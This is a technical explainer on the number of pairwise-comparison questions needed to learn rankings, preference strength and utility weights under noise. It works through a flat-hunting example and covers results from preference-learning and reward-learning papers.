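The calculation starts from Q(1, d) = 1 and Q(n, 0) = 1. The formula adds one option at a time: the new option brings n − 1 new boundaries, and each of them splits Q(n − 1, d − 1) of the existing cells in two. For ten flats in four dimensions, it gives 73,639 rankings, or about 2% of the 3.6 million. Taking logarithms gives the minimum number of questions:

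| Dimensions | 10 options | 100 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| 2 | 10 | 24 | 37 |
| 3 | 14 | 35 | 55 |
| 4 | 17 | 45 | 72 |
| No restriction | 22 | 525 | 8,530 |

With four dimensions, the minimum number of questions falls by only five for ten flats, but by a factor of more than a hundred for a thousand options. When n is much larger than d, the number of rankings grows in proportion to n^(2d), so the minimum number of questions is of order 2d log₂ n. This approximation is poor for short lists. With ten options and four dimensions, n^(2d) is 100 million, far more than the number of rankings that exist.

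Structure can also make the minimum harder to reach. A questioner reaches it only if nearly every question divides the remaining rankings in half, and the geometry may make such questions impossible. Jamieson and Nowak show that placing options along a parabola in two dimensions can create a cell with n − 1 sides. Crossing any side reverses the order of one pair, which changes the ranking. If a person's ideal point is in that cell, the questioner has to ask about all n − 1 pairs, because skipping one leaves two rankings possible. For 100 options, this means 99 questions, although the minimum from counting possible rankings is 24.

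Jamieson and Nowak consider such arrangements unrepresentative and study the average instead. Their algorithm takes the options in random order and places each new one among those already ranked. The person compares a pair only if their earlier answers don't already determine the result, that is, if the boundary for that pair passes through the cell that must contain their ideal point.

This cell shrinks quickly. Once the algorithm has ranked k options, the chance that a given boundary still passes through the cell is at most of order 1/k². The next option brings k new boundaries, so placing it takes about 1/k questions on average. The sum of 1/k over all the options grows like log n, and the average number of questions is at most a constant times d log₂ n. The proof assumes that every ranking in the model is equally likely. If some rankings are up to c times as likely as that, the average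 rises by at most a factor of c.

The algorithm never needed more than twice the counting minimum in simulations with 100 options in between 1 and 100 dimensions. Each number of dimensions tested had 25 runs.

The structure saves far fewer questions when pairs are chosen at random. A cell in d dimensions has at least d sides, so a random selection identifies the ranking only if it includes at least d particular pairs. For 100 options in four dimensions, even a 50% chance of identifying the ranking requires at least 84% of the pairs, or about 4,160 questions.

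### Learning weights

The agent might want to know how much the person cares about rent, commute, size and noise, instead of how she ranks the listed flats, so that it can predict her opinion of flats that are not on the list. Suppose she gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted scores. Doubling all the weights would change none of her error-free choices, so only their proportions matter. The agent can set one weight to 1 and measure the others against it, which leaves d − 1 unknown numbers for d features.

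If the agent wants each unknown number to a precision of ε, as a fraction of the range it could lie in, each has about 1/ε distinguishable values. All of them together have (1/ε)^(d−1) combinations, so the minimum number of questions is about:

(d − 1) × log₂(1/ε)

For ten weights at a precision of 1%, this is 9 × 6.64, or about 60 questions. Making each weight ten times as precise adds only 30 questions. Adding features increases the total more, and a hundred weights at 1% would take about 660 questions.

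These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because they depend on what 1% means. If the ten weights are shares in whole percentage points that add up to 100%, there are about 4.3 trillion combinations and the minimum falls to 42 questions. The formula also assumes that the agent can always find a pair of options that splits the remaining combinations in half.

Ten flats may not provide enough such pairs. Specifying four weights to within 1% takes about 20 bits, but ten flats described by four attributes have at most 73,639 possible rankings, so even a complete ranking provides no more than 16.2 bits. Many different sets of weights would give the same answers to all 45 questions. To distinguish between them, the agent would have to ask about other flats, real or imaginary.

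### Errors

All these counts assume error-free answers. If 25% of answers are wrong, each answer gives at most 0.19 bits. A ranking of ten flats contains 21.8 bits, so the agent needs at least about 115 answers to be nearly certain of the ranking.

In a simple method, the agent sorts the flats with 22 comparisons, repeating each one until one flat has been chosen six more times than the other. If errors are independent, each comparison takes about 12 answers, and the wrong flat wins about once in 730 comparisons. About 264 answers are therefore enough to give the agent at least a 97% chance of getting the whole ranking right. The best possible method needs a number of answers roughly between the earlier figure and this one.

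For long lists, Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact rate. If each answer is wrong with probability p, and I(p) is the information in an answer to a balanced question, the number of answers needed to rank n items approaches:

n log₂ n × [ 1 / I(p) + 1 / ((1 − 2p) × log₂((1 − p)/p)) ]

The first term represents the comparisons needed to get enough information to specify a ranking. The second represents roughly those needed to check it. Even an agent given the correct ranking could confirm it only by asking about each neighbouring pair often enough to rule out a mistake. Gu and Xu proved that a questioner needs the full number of comparisons for both. At an error rate of 25%, the terms are 5.30 and 1.26, so the total is 24% higher than the first term alone. At 10%, the total is 2.28, whereas the best method known before this result had a figure of 6.21 and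 the best known lower bound was 1.88.

The formula gives every pair the same error rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make more errors on close pairs, and those are often the neighbouring pairs that need checking. Suppose two flats differ in utility by 0.41, so the person chooses the better one 60% of the time. The agent asks n times and goes with the majority. To have 95% confidence in the result, the agent needs the 10-point margin above an even split to be at least 1.645 standard deviations:

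n = 1.645² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 65

Stopping as soon as one flat is eight choices ahead reduces the average to just under 40 answers. Halving the margin of a preference roughly quadruples the number of repeats needed, so a 55/45 preference takes about 270. If all nine neighbouring pairs in the person's ranking were 60/40 preferences, checking all of them by majority would take 585 answers in total. Even with 95% confidence in each pair, the whole order would be right only 63% of the time.

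### Repeating the same mistake

These calculations treat repeated answers as independent, which is plausible when each answer comes from a different person. When one person answers the same question again, Jamieson and Nowak consider it natural to assume that she may make the same mistake each time, which they call a persistent error. This is a modelling assumption, and evidence on real people is limited. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people's answers are not completely fixed, but it could not show how often they repeated a mistake.

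Suppose the person misreads the table the same way every time for 10% of pairs, and otherwise makes only occasional slips. Repeating questions corrects the slips but not the misreadings. The agent can recover her exact ranking only if she misreads none of the nine neighbouring pairs. The chance of that is 0.9⁹, or 39%, however many questions the agent asks, and it falls towards zero as the list gets longer. Gu and Xu cite a proof that sorting exactly with high probability is impossible when the questioner can ask about each pair only once.

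Other pairs can provide indirect evidence. To check whether the person prefers I to H, the agent can ask how each compares with F. If she prefers I to F and F to H, this counts as a vote for I over H. Jamieson and Nowak use such votes from many options at once. The method works when several options rank between the two being compared, but not for neighbours, since nothing ranks between them. It therefore produces an approximate ranking, in which the expected share of pairs in the wrong order falls as the list grows.

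The researchers tried the algorithm on 100 sonar recordings, using people's judgements of how similar the recordings sounded. For each recording, the algorithm had to rank the others by their similarity to it. This took on average 14.5% of the possible comparisons when it assumed two dimensions and 18.5% when it assumed three, or roughly 700 and 900 questions. Its rankings disagreed with 31% of the human judgements in two dimensions and 29% in three. Much of this disagreement came from assuming that so few dimensions could describe the judgements, because even the positions that the researchers had fitted to the full data contradicted 23% and 21% of them.

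### Contradictory answers

A person's answers may not fit any ranking. If she chooses I over H, H over B and B over I, any ranking must contradict at least one of her choices. Ailon makes no assumption about where such contradictions come from. Each pair has one fixed answer, which the questioner can learn by asking, and the aim is to find a ranking that contradicts as few of the answers as possible.

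The agent can first try quicksort, which needs relatively few questions. The agent picks a flat at random, asks the person to compare every other flat with it, and divides the others into those she likes more and those she likes less. It then repeats the process within each group. For ten flats and consistent answers, this takes about 24 questions on average. Ailon cites earlier work showing that even when answers are inconsistent, quicksort needs only order n log n questions for n flats, and that its ranking contradicts, on average, at most three times as many answers as the best possible ranking does.

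Ailon's own algorithm improves the quicksort ranking by sampling further answers to find options that would fit better elsewhere. It also divides the list into blocks whose order is fairly clear. The number of contradictions can then come within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. For example, if the best ranking of 100 options contradicts 500 answers, ε = 0.1 allows at most 550 contradictions. The algorithm needs at most order ε⁻⁶ n log⁵ n questions, which is far fewer than the n(n − 1)/2 pairs for very long lists.

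For shorter lists, the guarantee has little practical value. At a tolerance of 10%, ε⁻⁶ is a million, so for a thousand options the formula gives a number far above the 499,500 pairs that exist. Ailon's result does show that, when the list is long enough, a questioner who uses earlier answers to choose the next pairs does not have to ask about nearly every pair, even if some answers contradict each other.

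False answers can slow learning more when a person corrects whole rankings. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) studies a system that proposes a ranking of n options in each round, after which the person either accepts it or points out a pair in the wrong order. With truthful corrections, this takes order n log n rounds, the same as sorting. If up to k corrections are false, it takes order n log n + nk rounds, so each false correction can add order n rounds. The increase is this large because every proposal must be a proper ranking. The system could follow the majority of the still-plausible rankings on each pair, but those majorities can form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. If it could propose such a cycle, each false correction would add only a constant number of rounds. The paper also shows that when d feature weights determine the ranking, a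 false correction adds order d rounds instead of order n.

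## What comparisons leave out about strength of preference

With enough independent answers, a questioner can recover a person's ranking of the flats even if some of the answers are wrong. But if she never makes an error, her answers give only the order of the flats, not how much more she likes one than another. Once she has compared all 45 pairs, further comparisons add nothing about the size of those differences.

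Suppose she prefers flat I to H and H to B. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 fit this order, and so do 10, 1 and 0, although H is nearly as good as I in the first set and barely better than B in the second. She gives the same answers to all three comparisons either way, because each answer depends only on which utility is larger. Her answers also stay the same under any increasing transformation of the utilities, meaning any change that keeps them in the same order.

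The gaps matter when a choice involves chance, though someone who is only picking a flat can ignore them. Suppose the landlord of H wants an answer today, while the landlord of I will toss a coin between her and another applicant. If she waits and loses, only B will be left. Waiting has an expected utility of 5 with both sets of numbers, so she should take H if its utility is 9 and wait if its utility is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a similar example, in which raising the best outcome's utility from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but changes which of two gambles looks better.

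An AI system that learns from comparisons can face the same problem. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risk is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. But a person prefers winning to safety and safety to losing for any positive prize, so even error-free comparisons of the three outcomes cannot show whether the risk is worth taking.

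An agent who learns the feature weights from the previous section, such as how the person trades rent against size, can calculate how far apart two flats are for her even if she never errs, but only by assuming that she adds up weighted scores. Cubing every flat's total would leave all her answers unchanged, so without that assumption the agent couldn't rule out the cubed totals. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a related result for systems whose rewards add up over time. In some environments, the order of all possible sequences of behaviour determines the rewards up to a common multiplier, while in others it determines little more than the order of the rewards.

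### Strength from inconsistent choices

Inconsistent answers can reveal what consistent ones hide. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the questioner can work backwards from the proportion p of times she chooses the better flat:

difference in utility = ln(p / (1 − p))

If people choose one option over another 73% of the time, for instance, the utilities of the two options differ by 1. Skalse and colleagues point out that, oddly, noisy comparisons of this kind contain more information about utilities than perfect ones. With unlimited data, the noisy comparisons determine each utility up to a constant added to all of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses this result to show that such comparisons are enough to work out the best behaviour for an AI system when the evaluator can see everything relevant.

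Unlimited data is a demanding condition. A single choice carries almost no information about the size of a difference, as in Xing's experiment with tilted bars, so the questioner has to estimate a frequency. After n independent answers, the standard error of the estimated difference, which is roughly its typical distance from the truth, is about 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)). The table gives the number of answers that bring it down to 0.2:

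| Difference in utility | Better flat chosen | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3,760 |

When two flats differ by 1, the majority of 11 answers identifies the better one with 95% confidence. Estimating the size of that difference takes 127 answers, and even then the 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. Halving the width of that range would take four times as many answers.

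Strong preferences are the hardest to measure because the person rarely goes against them. At a difference of 5, there is a 43% chance that she picks the better flat in all 127 answers. If she does, the formula gives an infinite difference, and the questioner learns only that the preference is strong.

Estimates of preference strength also depend on the assumed model of error. Thurstone's bell-curve model and Bradley–Terry nearly agree about moderate preferences. Choosing one flat 88% of the time implies a difference 2 times as large as choosing it 73% of the time under Bradley–Terry, and 1.9 times as large under Thurstone. For a flat chosen 99.9% of the time, the ratios are 6.9 and 5.0. If the person instead slips on 10% of questions regardless of the flats, she picks the flat she prefers 90% of the time in every pair. A questioner who applies the Bradley–Terry formula would conclude that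 all the differences are 2.2, even though the frequencies contain no information about strength. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

In practice, developers fit one set of scores to answers about many pairs. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar work out what those scores mean when people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, odds multiply, so if people choose I over H at odds of 2 to 1 and H over B at 3 to 1, they should choose I over B at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If they choose I over B only 75% of the time, no set of scores reproduces all three frequencies.

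Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting then produces the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true frequencies. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two probability distributions, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. A developer who asks the same people about different pairs can therefore get different scores.

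After 131,072 simulated comparisons, the fitted model's predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 points when they did not. The scores approached the same values in both cases, so the error was larger because the model could not represent the choices, and more data cannot fix that.

The comparisons also have to connect the options. If an agent compares the cheap flats only with each other and the expensive flats only with each other, the comparisons don't determine the gap between the two groups. Pukdee and colleagues use this idea to measure how well a dataset's comparisons cover the differences that matter later. In their simulations, poor coverage reliably predicted poor accuracy, though good coverage did not guarantee accuracy. Wider gaps between scores also helped. When they kept the order of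 the options but spaced the scores evenly, a model learned the order more accurately from the same small number of comparisons.

### Lottery questions

A questioner can also measure strength of preference without relying on errors, by offering a lottery as one of the two options. Frank Ramsey proposed this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. Suppose flat D is the person's favourite and flat E her least favourite, and the agent gives them utilities of 1 and 0. To place flat H between them, the agent asks whether she would rather have H for certain or a lottery with a 50% chance of D and a 50% chance of E.

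The lottery's expected utility is 0.5, so if she chooses H, its utility is above 0.5. The agent then raises the chance of D to 75%. If she now prefers the lottery, H's utility is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the agent next tries 62.5%. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024 of the scale. Those answers supply ten bits, the first ten binary digits of the utility, which is consistent with the limit of one bit per answer.

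Finding the best and worst of ten flats takes at most 13 ordinary comparisons. Placing the other eight on the scale between them, to within about 1 part in 1,000, takes another 80 lottery questions. The total of 93 is about four times the 22 comparisons needed for a ranking, but fewer than the 127 answers needed for a rough estimate of one difference from inconsistent choices.

The utilities still have no natural zero or unit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone finds a holiday in Bangkok exactly as desirable as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. If they have 1 and 5, Bangkok has 4. In both cases Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Two people can therefore give identical answers to every lottery question even if one would love to go to Cardiff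 and the other finds it only the least bad option.

Unlike the Bradley–Terry method, which needs inconsistent answers, halving works best for someone who answers consistently. If she errs on 10% of questions, the chance of ten correct answers is 35%. One early mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the scale, and the agent can recover only by repeating questions. The later questions are also the hardest. Suppose D and E differ by 4 on the Bradley–Terry scale and she values a lottery at its expected utility. After four correct answers, every remaining lottery is within 0.25 of flat H, so she chooses correctly at most 56% of the time.

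A more basic objection is that people misjudge probabilities. Suppose H's utility is 0.65, but the person treats a 75% chance as if it were 65%. She will be indifferent between H and the lottery when the chance of D is 75%, and the agent will record a utility of 0.75. Further questions only make the agent more confident in the wrong number. The agent's method assumes that people rank lotteries by the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Economists call this assumption expected utility theory, and Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that it has faced both empirical and conceptual criticism.

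Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain principles behaves as if maximising expected utility. They did not prove that any particular person satisfies those principles. The agent can test whether someone does by measuring the utility of the same flat in two ways. If lotteries between D and E give flat I a utility of 0.8 and H a utility of 0.6, that person should be indifferent between H and a lottery with a 75% chance of I and a 25% chance of E, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If she demands an 85% chance of I, expected utility does not describe her choices, and the agent has no single number to report for H.

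Whether these numbers measure strength of liking is also debatable. A person might choose H over a lottery with a 90% chance of D because she likes H almost as much as D, or because she hates gambling with where she lives. Either reason gives H a high utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes this kind of utility as very different from the older concept, which concerned pleasure. A high number helps predict how she will handle other risks, but it may not show how much happier she would be in one flat than another.

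### Averages across people

Strength matters again when a developer wants one AI system to serve many people. Casper and colleagues give an example with two types of behaviour, A and B. Evaluators always value A at 1. They value B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, although B's average value is 0.4 × 10 = 4. More comparisons would only confirm the 60%, and the result would be the same if evaluators valued B at 1,000 instead of 10 in the 40% of cases. Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons favour options with a high median value over those with a high average.

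The same arithmetic applies if 40% of people love B and the rest have no use for it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that a model trained on pooled comparisons, without seeing what distinguishes the people or situations, ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often an option beats the others. In effect, this replaces each person's utility for an option with the share of alternatives they like less, then averages those shares, so very high and very low utilities lose much of their influence. In one of the paper's examples, the model gives too little weight to a few low-income students' strong preference for information on Pell Grants.

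*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm using only the order of people's preferences can reliably identify the language model they would like best overall. For example, one model might correct a factual error in reply to one prompt, while another improves the style of a reply to a different prompt. Knowing which reply people prefer for each prompt does not show which improvement matters more to them. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better replies.

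Errors of the kind the Bradley–Terry model assumes help comparisons reflect strength of preference a little. The people in Casper and colleagues' example never err. If their choices followed the model, those who prefer A by 1 would choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B by 9 would almost always choose B, so B would win 56% of comparisons. But the option with the higher average would not always win. If the first group preferred A by 3 instead of 1, A would win 57% of comparisons even though B's average would still be higher.

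The model's fit doesn't reveal this problem. With only two options, a single difference in score reproduces the 57% exactly, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly even though it ranks the options in the wrong order by average utility. This happens because the logistic function is nearly flat for large differences. Someone who prefers B by 7 affects the overall percentage barely more than someone who prefers it by 4, whereas the average counts every unit equally.

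Asking each person twice can reveal a difference between groups that single answers hide. In the divided group, 60% prefer A by 3 and 40% prefer B by 7. In a mild group, everyone prefers A by 0.29. If each person answers once, A wins 57% of comparisons in both groups. If each person answers twice independently, people choose the same option both times in 51% of cases in the mild group and 95% in the divided group.

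In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), Aiyer and Shao work out how many answers each person must give about the same pair and task for a developer to rank options by average utility. They build on an earlier proof by Gölz and colleagues that one answer may not be enough, however many people take part. The result rests on writing a person's difference in utility as a sum. If she chooses A with probability p and B with probability q = 1 − p, then:

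difference in utility = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

The term p³ is the chance that she chooses A three times in a row. A developer can estimate its average over the population from the fraction of people who do so, without knowing anyone's p. With more answers per person, the developer can estimate more terms, and the sum converges quickly. For a true difference of 1, one term gives 0.46, four give 0.89 and eight give 0.98.

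The number of answers needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate, because when each person gives only a few answers, every combination of answers can be equally common in two populations whose rankings by average utility are opposite.

A more obvious method does much worse. It estimates each person's difference separately, limits each estimate to the range known to be possible, and averages the results. Suppose the largest possible difference is 1 and a person's true difference is 1. If chance pushes her estimate above 1, the method reduces it to 1, but if chance pushes it below 1, the low estimate stands. Her estimate is therefore too low on average, and including more people does not remove the bias.

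Aiyer and Shao compared these methods in simulations with five options. The table shows the first number of answers per person, from a list of values they tried, at which each method would find the correct ranking given enough people:

| Gap in average utility | Separate estimates | Corrected sum | Randomised sum, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.84 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.14 |
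| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.24 |

The last column is for a method in which most people answer only once or twice and a few answer more often, so the average number of answers per person stays below a fixed limit however small the gap is. The method gives later answers extra weight to make up for their rarity.

These methods still need very many people. Aiyer and Shao also simulated a population based on votes from Chatbot Arena, with a gap of 0.005 and up to 32 answers per person and task. The randomised method found the full ranking in 9% of runs with 100,000 combinations of person and task, 64% with a million and nearly all with ten million. The method that estimates each person separately found it in 3% of runs with 100,000 combinations and in none with a million or more.

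Existing datasets rarely contain the necessary repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite a Chatbot Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their results also assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds with the same known noise level for everyone. This assumption gives people's utilities the common unit that lottery questions could not provide.

Measuring strength of preference by repeating a comparison assumes that the repeated answers are independent. If people with mild preferences all remembered and repeated their first answers, they would agree with themselves 100% of the time, and a developer would mistake their slight leanings for strong and opposing preferences.

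## Choosing the most informative comparison

A two-way answer gives at most one bit of information on average, and a badly chosen question gives much less. Choosing questions well can avoid that loss.

Suppose the letting agent knows that the person ranks flats by a single feature, and thinks rent, commute, size and noise are equally likely to be that feature. Identifying it takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agent asks about H and I, someone who cares about rent or commute picks H, and someone who cares about size or noise picks I, so the answer gives exactly one bit. If she picks I, asking about A and G then identifies the feature, because G is larger and A is quieter. Asking about D and H instead would give no information, because D is both larger and quieter than H, so the agent already knows she would choose D.

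If the agent had started by comparing D and E, three of the four possible people would have chosen D, and the answer would have given 0.81 bits of information on average. No choice of comparisons could bring the average number of answers needed below two.

### Questions and rounds

Much of the saving comes from adaptive questioning, which means choosing each question based on earlier answers. Suppose the agent wants to know how much extra rent the person would pay for a quiet flat over an otherwise identical loud one. Her limit is between £0 and £512 a month, and the agent wants to place it within a 50p interval. There are 1,024 such intervals, so identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information if all are equally likely. If the agent starts by asking whether she would take the quiet flat for £256 more, and keeps halving the range as with the lottery questions, ten error-free answers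 are enough.

An agent who has to write all the questions in advance needs 1,023 of them, one for every boundary between neighbouring intervals. Nearly all the answers will be redundant, since a person who accepts £300 would also accept every lower price. The waste comes partly from fixing the list and partly from the kind of question, because a comparison can only reveal whether the person's limit is above or below a price. If the agent could instead ask whether each binary digit of the interval's number is a 1, ten questions written in advance would be enough.

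Between these extremes, the agent can ask several questions in each round. With two rounds, it first asks about 31 evenly spaced prices, which narrows the range to 32 intervals, and then asks about the 31 boundaries between those intervals.

| Rounds | Questions per round | Total questions | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 9 or 10 | 28 | 0.36 |
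| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Using two rounds instead of one reduces the number of questions by 94%. Using ten rounds instead of five reduces it by only five questions, which may not be worth the extra waiting.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) describes the same trade-off for robots. A robot that picks one question at a time has to repeat a slow calculation after every answer while the person waits, and participants in an earlier study complained about the speed. A batch of questions needs only one such calculation, and several people with similar preferences can answer it in parallel. But the robot chooses each question in the batch without knowing the answers to the others, so it may need more questions in total.

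The questions in a batch also have to differ from one another. Suppose the agent fills its first batch with the 31 prices that would each be most informative alone, all within £7.50 of £256. Each would give nearly a full bit, but together they give only 1.3 bits, because most of the answers repeat each other. The 31 evenly spaced prices give 5 bits. Finding the best batch would require considering every combination of answers, which quickly becomes impractical. The robotics paper therefore uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical model that favours batches whose questions are informative and unlike each other.

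### Several unknown weights

Adaptive questioning also takes fewer questions than a fixed list when the agent wants to learn several feature weights. As before, d weights leave d − 1 unknown numbers. Repeatedly halving each number's range to reach a precision of ε takes about (d − 1) × log₂(1/ε) questions, while a fixed list that checks every boundary for each number takes about (d − 1)/ε. For ten weights at 1% precision, the totals are 63 and 891 questions.

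A fixed list can be shorter if each question involves several weights, but not by much. Fewer than 418 questions would divide the space of nine unknown weights into fewer regions than the 100⁹ combinations the agent has to tell apart. A fixed list therefore needs on the order of d/ε questions, compared with d log(1/ε) for adaptive halving.

These counts assume that the person adds up weighted scores and never makes mistakes, and that the agent can invent flats with any features it chooses. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows which parts of the contrast still hold when some of these assumptions fail. The paper distinguishes passive learning, where the pairs come at random from a source the learner doesn't control, from active learning, where the learner constructs the pairs.

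If answers contain no errors, a passive learner needs order d/ε random pairs to predict a person's answers to new pairs from the same source. Here ε is the share of predictions that are wrong, not the error in the estimated weights. A learner can predict perfectly and still know nothing about the weights. In a counterexample from Ge and colleagues, one option in every pair is better on every feature. A person who sees only such pairs of flats always takes the one that is cheaper, nearer, larger and quieter. Her answers are easy to predict, but they don't reveal how she trades rent against noise.

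An active learner avoids this problem by constructing pairs that force a trade-off. Ge and colleagues prove that on the order of d log(√d/ε) error-free answers are then enough to recover the weights. Their method narrows down one weight at a time by halving its range of possible values. The √d appears because they measure the combined error across all the weights.

When answers contain Bradley–Terry errors, even a passive learner can recover the weights if the pairs are varied enough, because how often errors occur depends on how strong the preferences are. The active method repeats each question and takes the majority answer, and it stops refining a weight when the vote is too close. Ge and colleagues' theorem implies that under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of repeats per question grows in proportion to d/ε², so the logarithmic growth disappears.

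Choosing better comparisons could not restore the exponential saving. If changing a weight by 0.01 alters the difference in utility between any two available options by at most 0.01, the probability of a choice changes by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Settling a preference of 50.25% against 49.75% by majority, with 95% confidence, takes about 108,000 answers. If the person erred on a fixed share of questions, however close the options were, errors would multiply the number of questions by a roughly constant factor, and halving would keep its advantage. The exponential saving therefore depends on whether people can still answer reliably when the options are nearly equal.

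### Easy questions

Halving the possibilities tends to lead to options that are hard to tell apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for plates. Every speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely to be her favourite. Asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s divides the range in half, but she could hardly see the difference.

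A popular criterion for choosing questions, called volume removal, leads to pairs like this. The robot assigns a probability to every possible set of preferences. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with those preferences would have answered that way. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the robot chooses the question that is expected to reduce this sum most.

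Suppose the robot expects the person to choose the first option with probability p. If she does, the total falls from 1 to p, a loss of 1 − p. If she chooses the second option, the loss is p. Weighting each loss by its probability gives:

expected removal = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The robot expects a question to remove the most probability, half the total, when p, the chance that the person picks the first option, is one half. Two identical options always reach this maximum because the person can only pick at random. But the answer then halves the probability of every possible set of preferences, so once the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, they are the same as before the question.

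Bıyık and colleagues prove this for any number of identical options. They add that volume removal worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended to get stuck on other, more useful questions.

Information gain avoids the problem because it subtracts the entropy that the answer would still have if the robot knew the person's preferences. For identical options, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. The table compares the two criteria for a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model and whose utility falls by 1 for every m/s away from her ideal speed:

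| Speeds offered (m/s) | Expected removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 50% | 0.007 |
| 2.5 and 7.5 | 50% | 0.74 |
| 0 and 10 | 50% | 0.76 |

Volume removal does not distinguish between these questions, whereas information gain favours the easier ones.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the criteria in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, with 100 random sets of preferences. Learning was faster with information gain in every task. The simulated users also made fewer errors with it, especially on the early questions, although they made only slightly more errors when the questions were random.

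The researchers then tested both methods with people. Fifteen participants judged the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve judged a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also found significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart.

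At the end of the simulated tasks, participants watched the behaviour produced by each method's learned weights, and they significantly preferred the behaviour learned with information gain (p < 0.05). Since each method asked 15 questions, this is evidence that information gain learned their preferences better from the same number of answers. The study did not include random questions, so it did not measure how much careful selection improves on random selection.

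### When to stop

Each question also takes the person's time and effort. Bıyık and colleagues express this as a penalty in bits and subtract it from the information gain. The robot stops when even the best remaining question would gain less than its penalty. They tuned the penalty on 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 others. On average, the robot stopped close to the point where total gain minus total penalty was highest.

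They also offer a proof that the rule is optimal. It relies on answers overlapping, so that asking a question after others gains no more on average than asking it now. This is true when the further questions are fixed in advance, but someone who chooses each question based on earlier answers can sometimes do better by continuing.

In the earlier example, the agent is 95% sure that the person prefers flat I to flat F, her error rate is 10%, and a question about this pair gains 0.115 bits. If each question carries a penalty of 0.13 bits and there is no better pair, the agent stops under the rule. But it would do better to ask once and repeat the question only if she chooses F, which happens 14% of the time. That answer would leave the agent much less certain, so the repeat would gain 0.47 bits if her errors are independent, or 0.34 after the penalty. On average, the repeat adds 0.14 × 0.34,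 or about 0.048 bits, which is more than the 0.015 bits lost on the first question.

### Searching through millions of pairs

A computer that chooses questions by information gain may have to evaluate millions of pairs. Ten thousand foods, for example, form almost 50 million. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) develops two simpler rules for choosing pairs. It represents foods and a person's ideal as points in the same space, as Jamieson and Nowak did, but also models errors in the person's answers.

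Both rules select a pair of options that differ mainly along the direction in which the person's ideal is most uncertain. If an agent knows her ideal flat size to within 5 m² but her ideal commute only to within half an hour, it should ask about flats that differ mainly in commute. One rule also requires both answers to be about equally likely. Checking this takes roughly as much computation as calculating the information gain.

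The other rule only requires the boundary between the two options to pass through the current best estimate of her ideal. The answers may be somewhat unbalanced, but when uncertainty is large compared with the noise, each has a probability of at least about 37%, and the question yields at least about 0.95 bits of information. Canal and colleagues' formulas give about 16 million basic operations for this rule and 4 billion for information gain, ignoring constant factors, with a million candidate pairs in four dimensions and 1,000 sampled guesses about her ideal.

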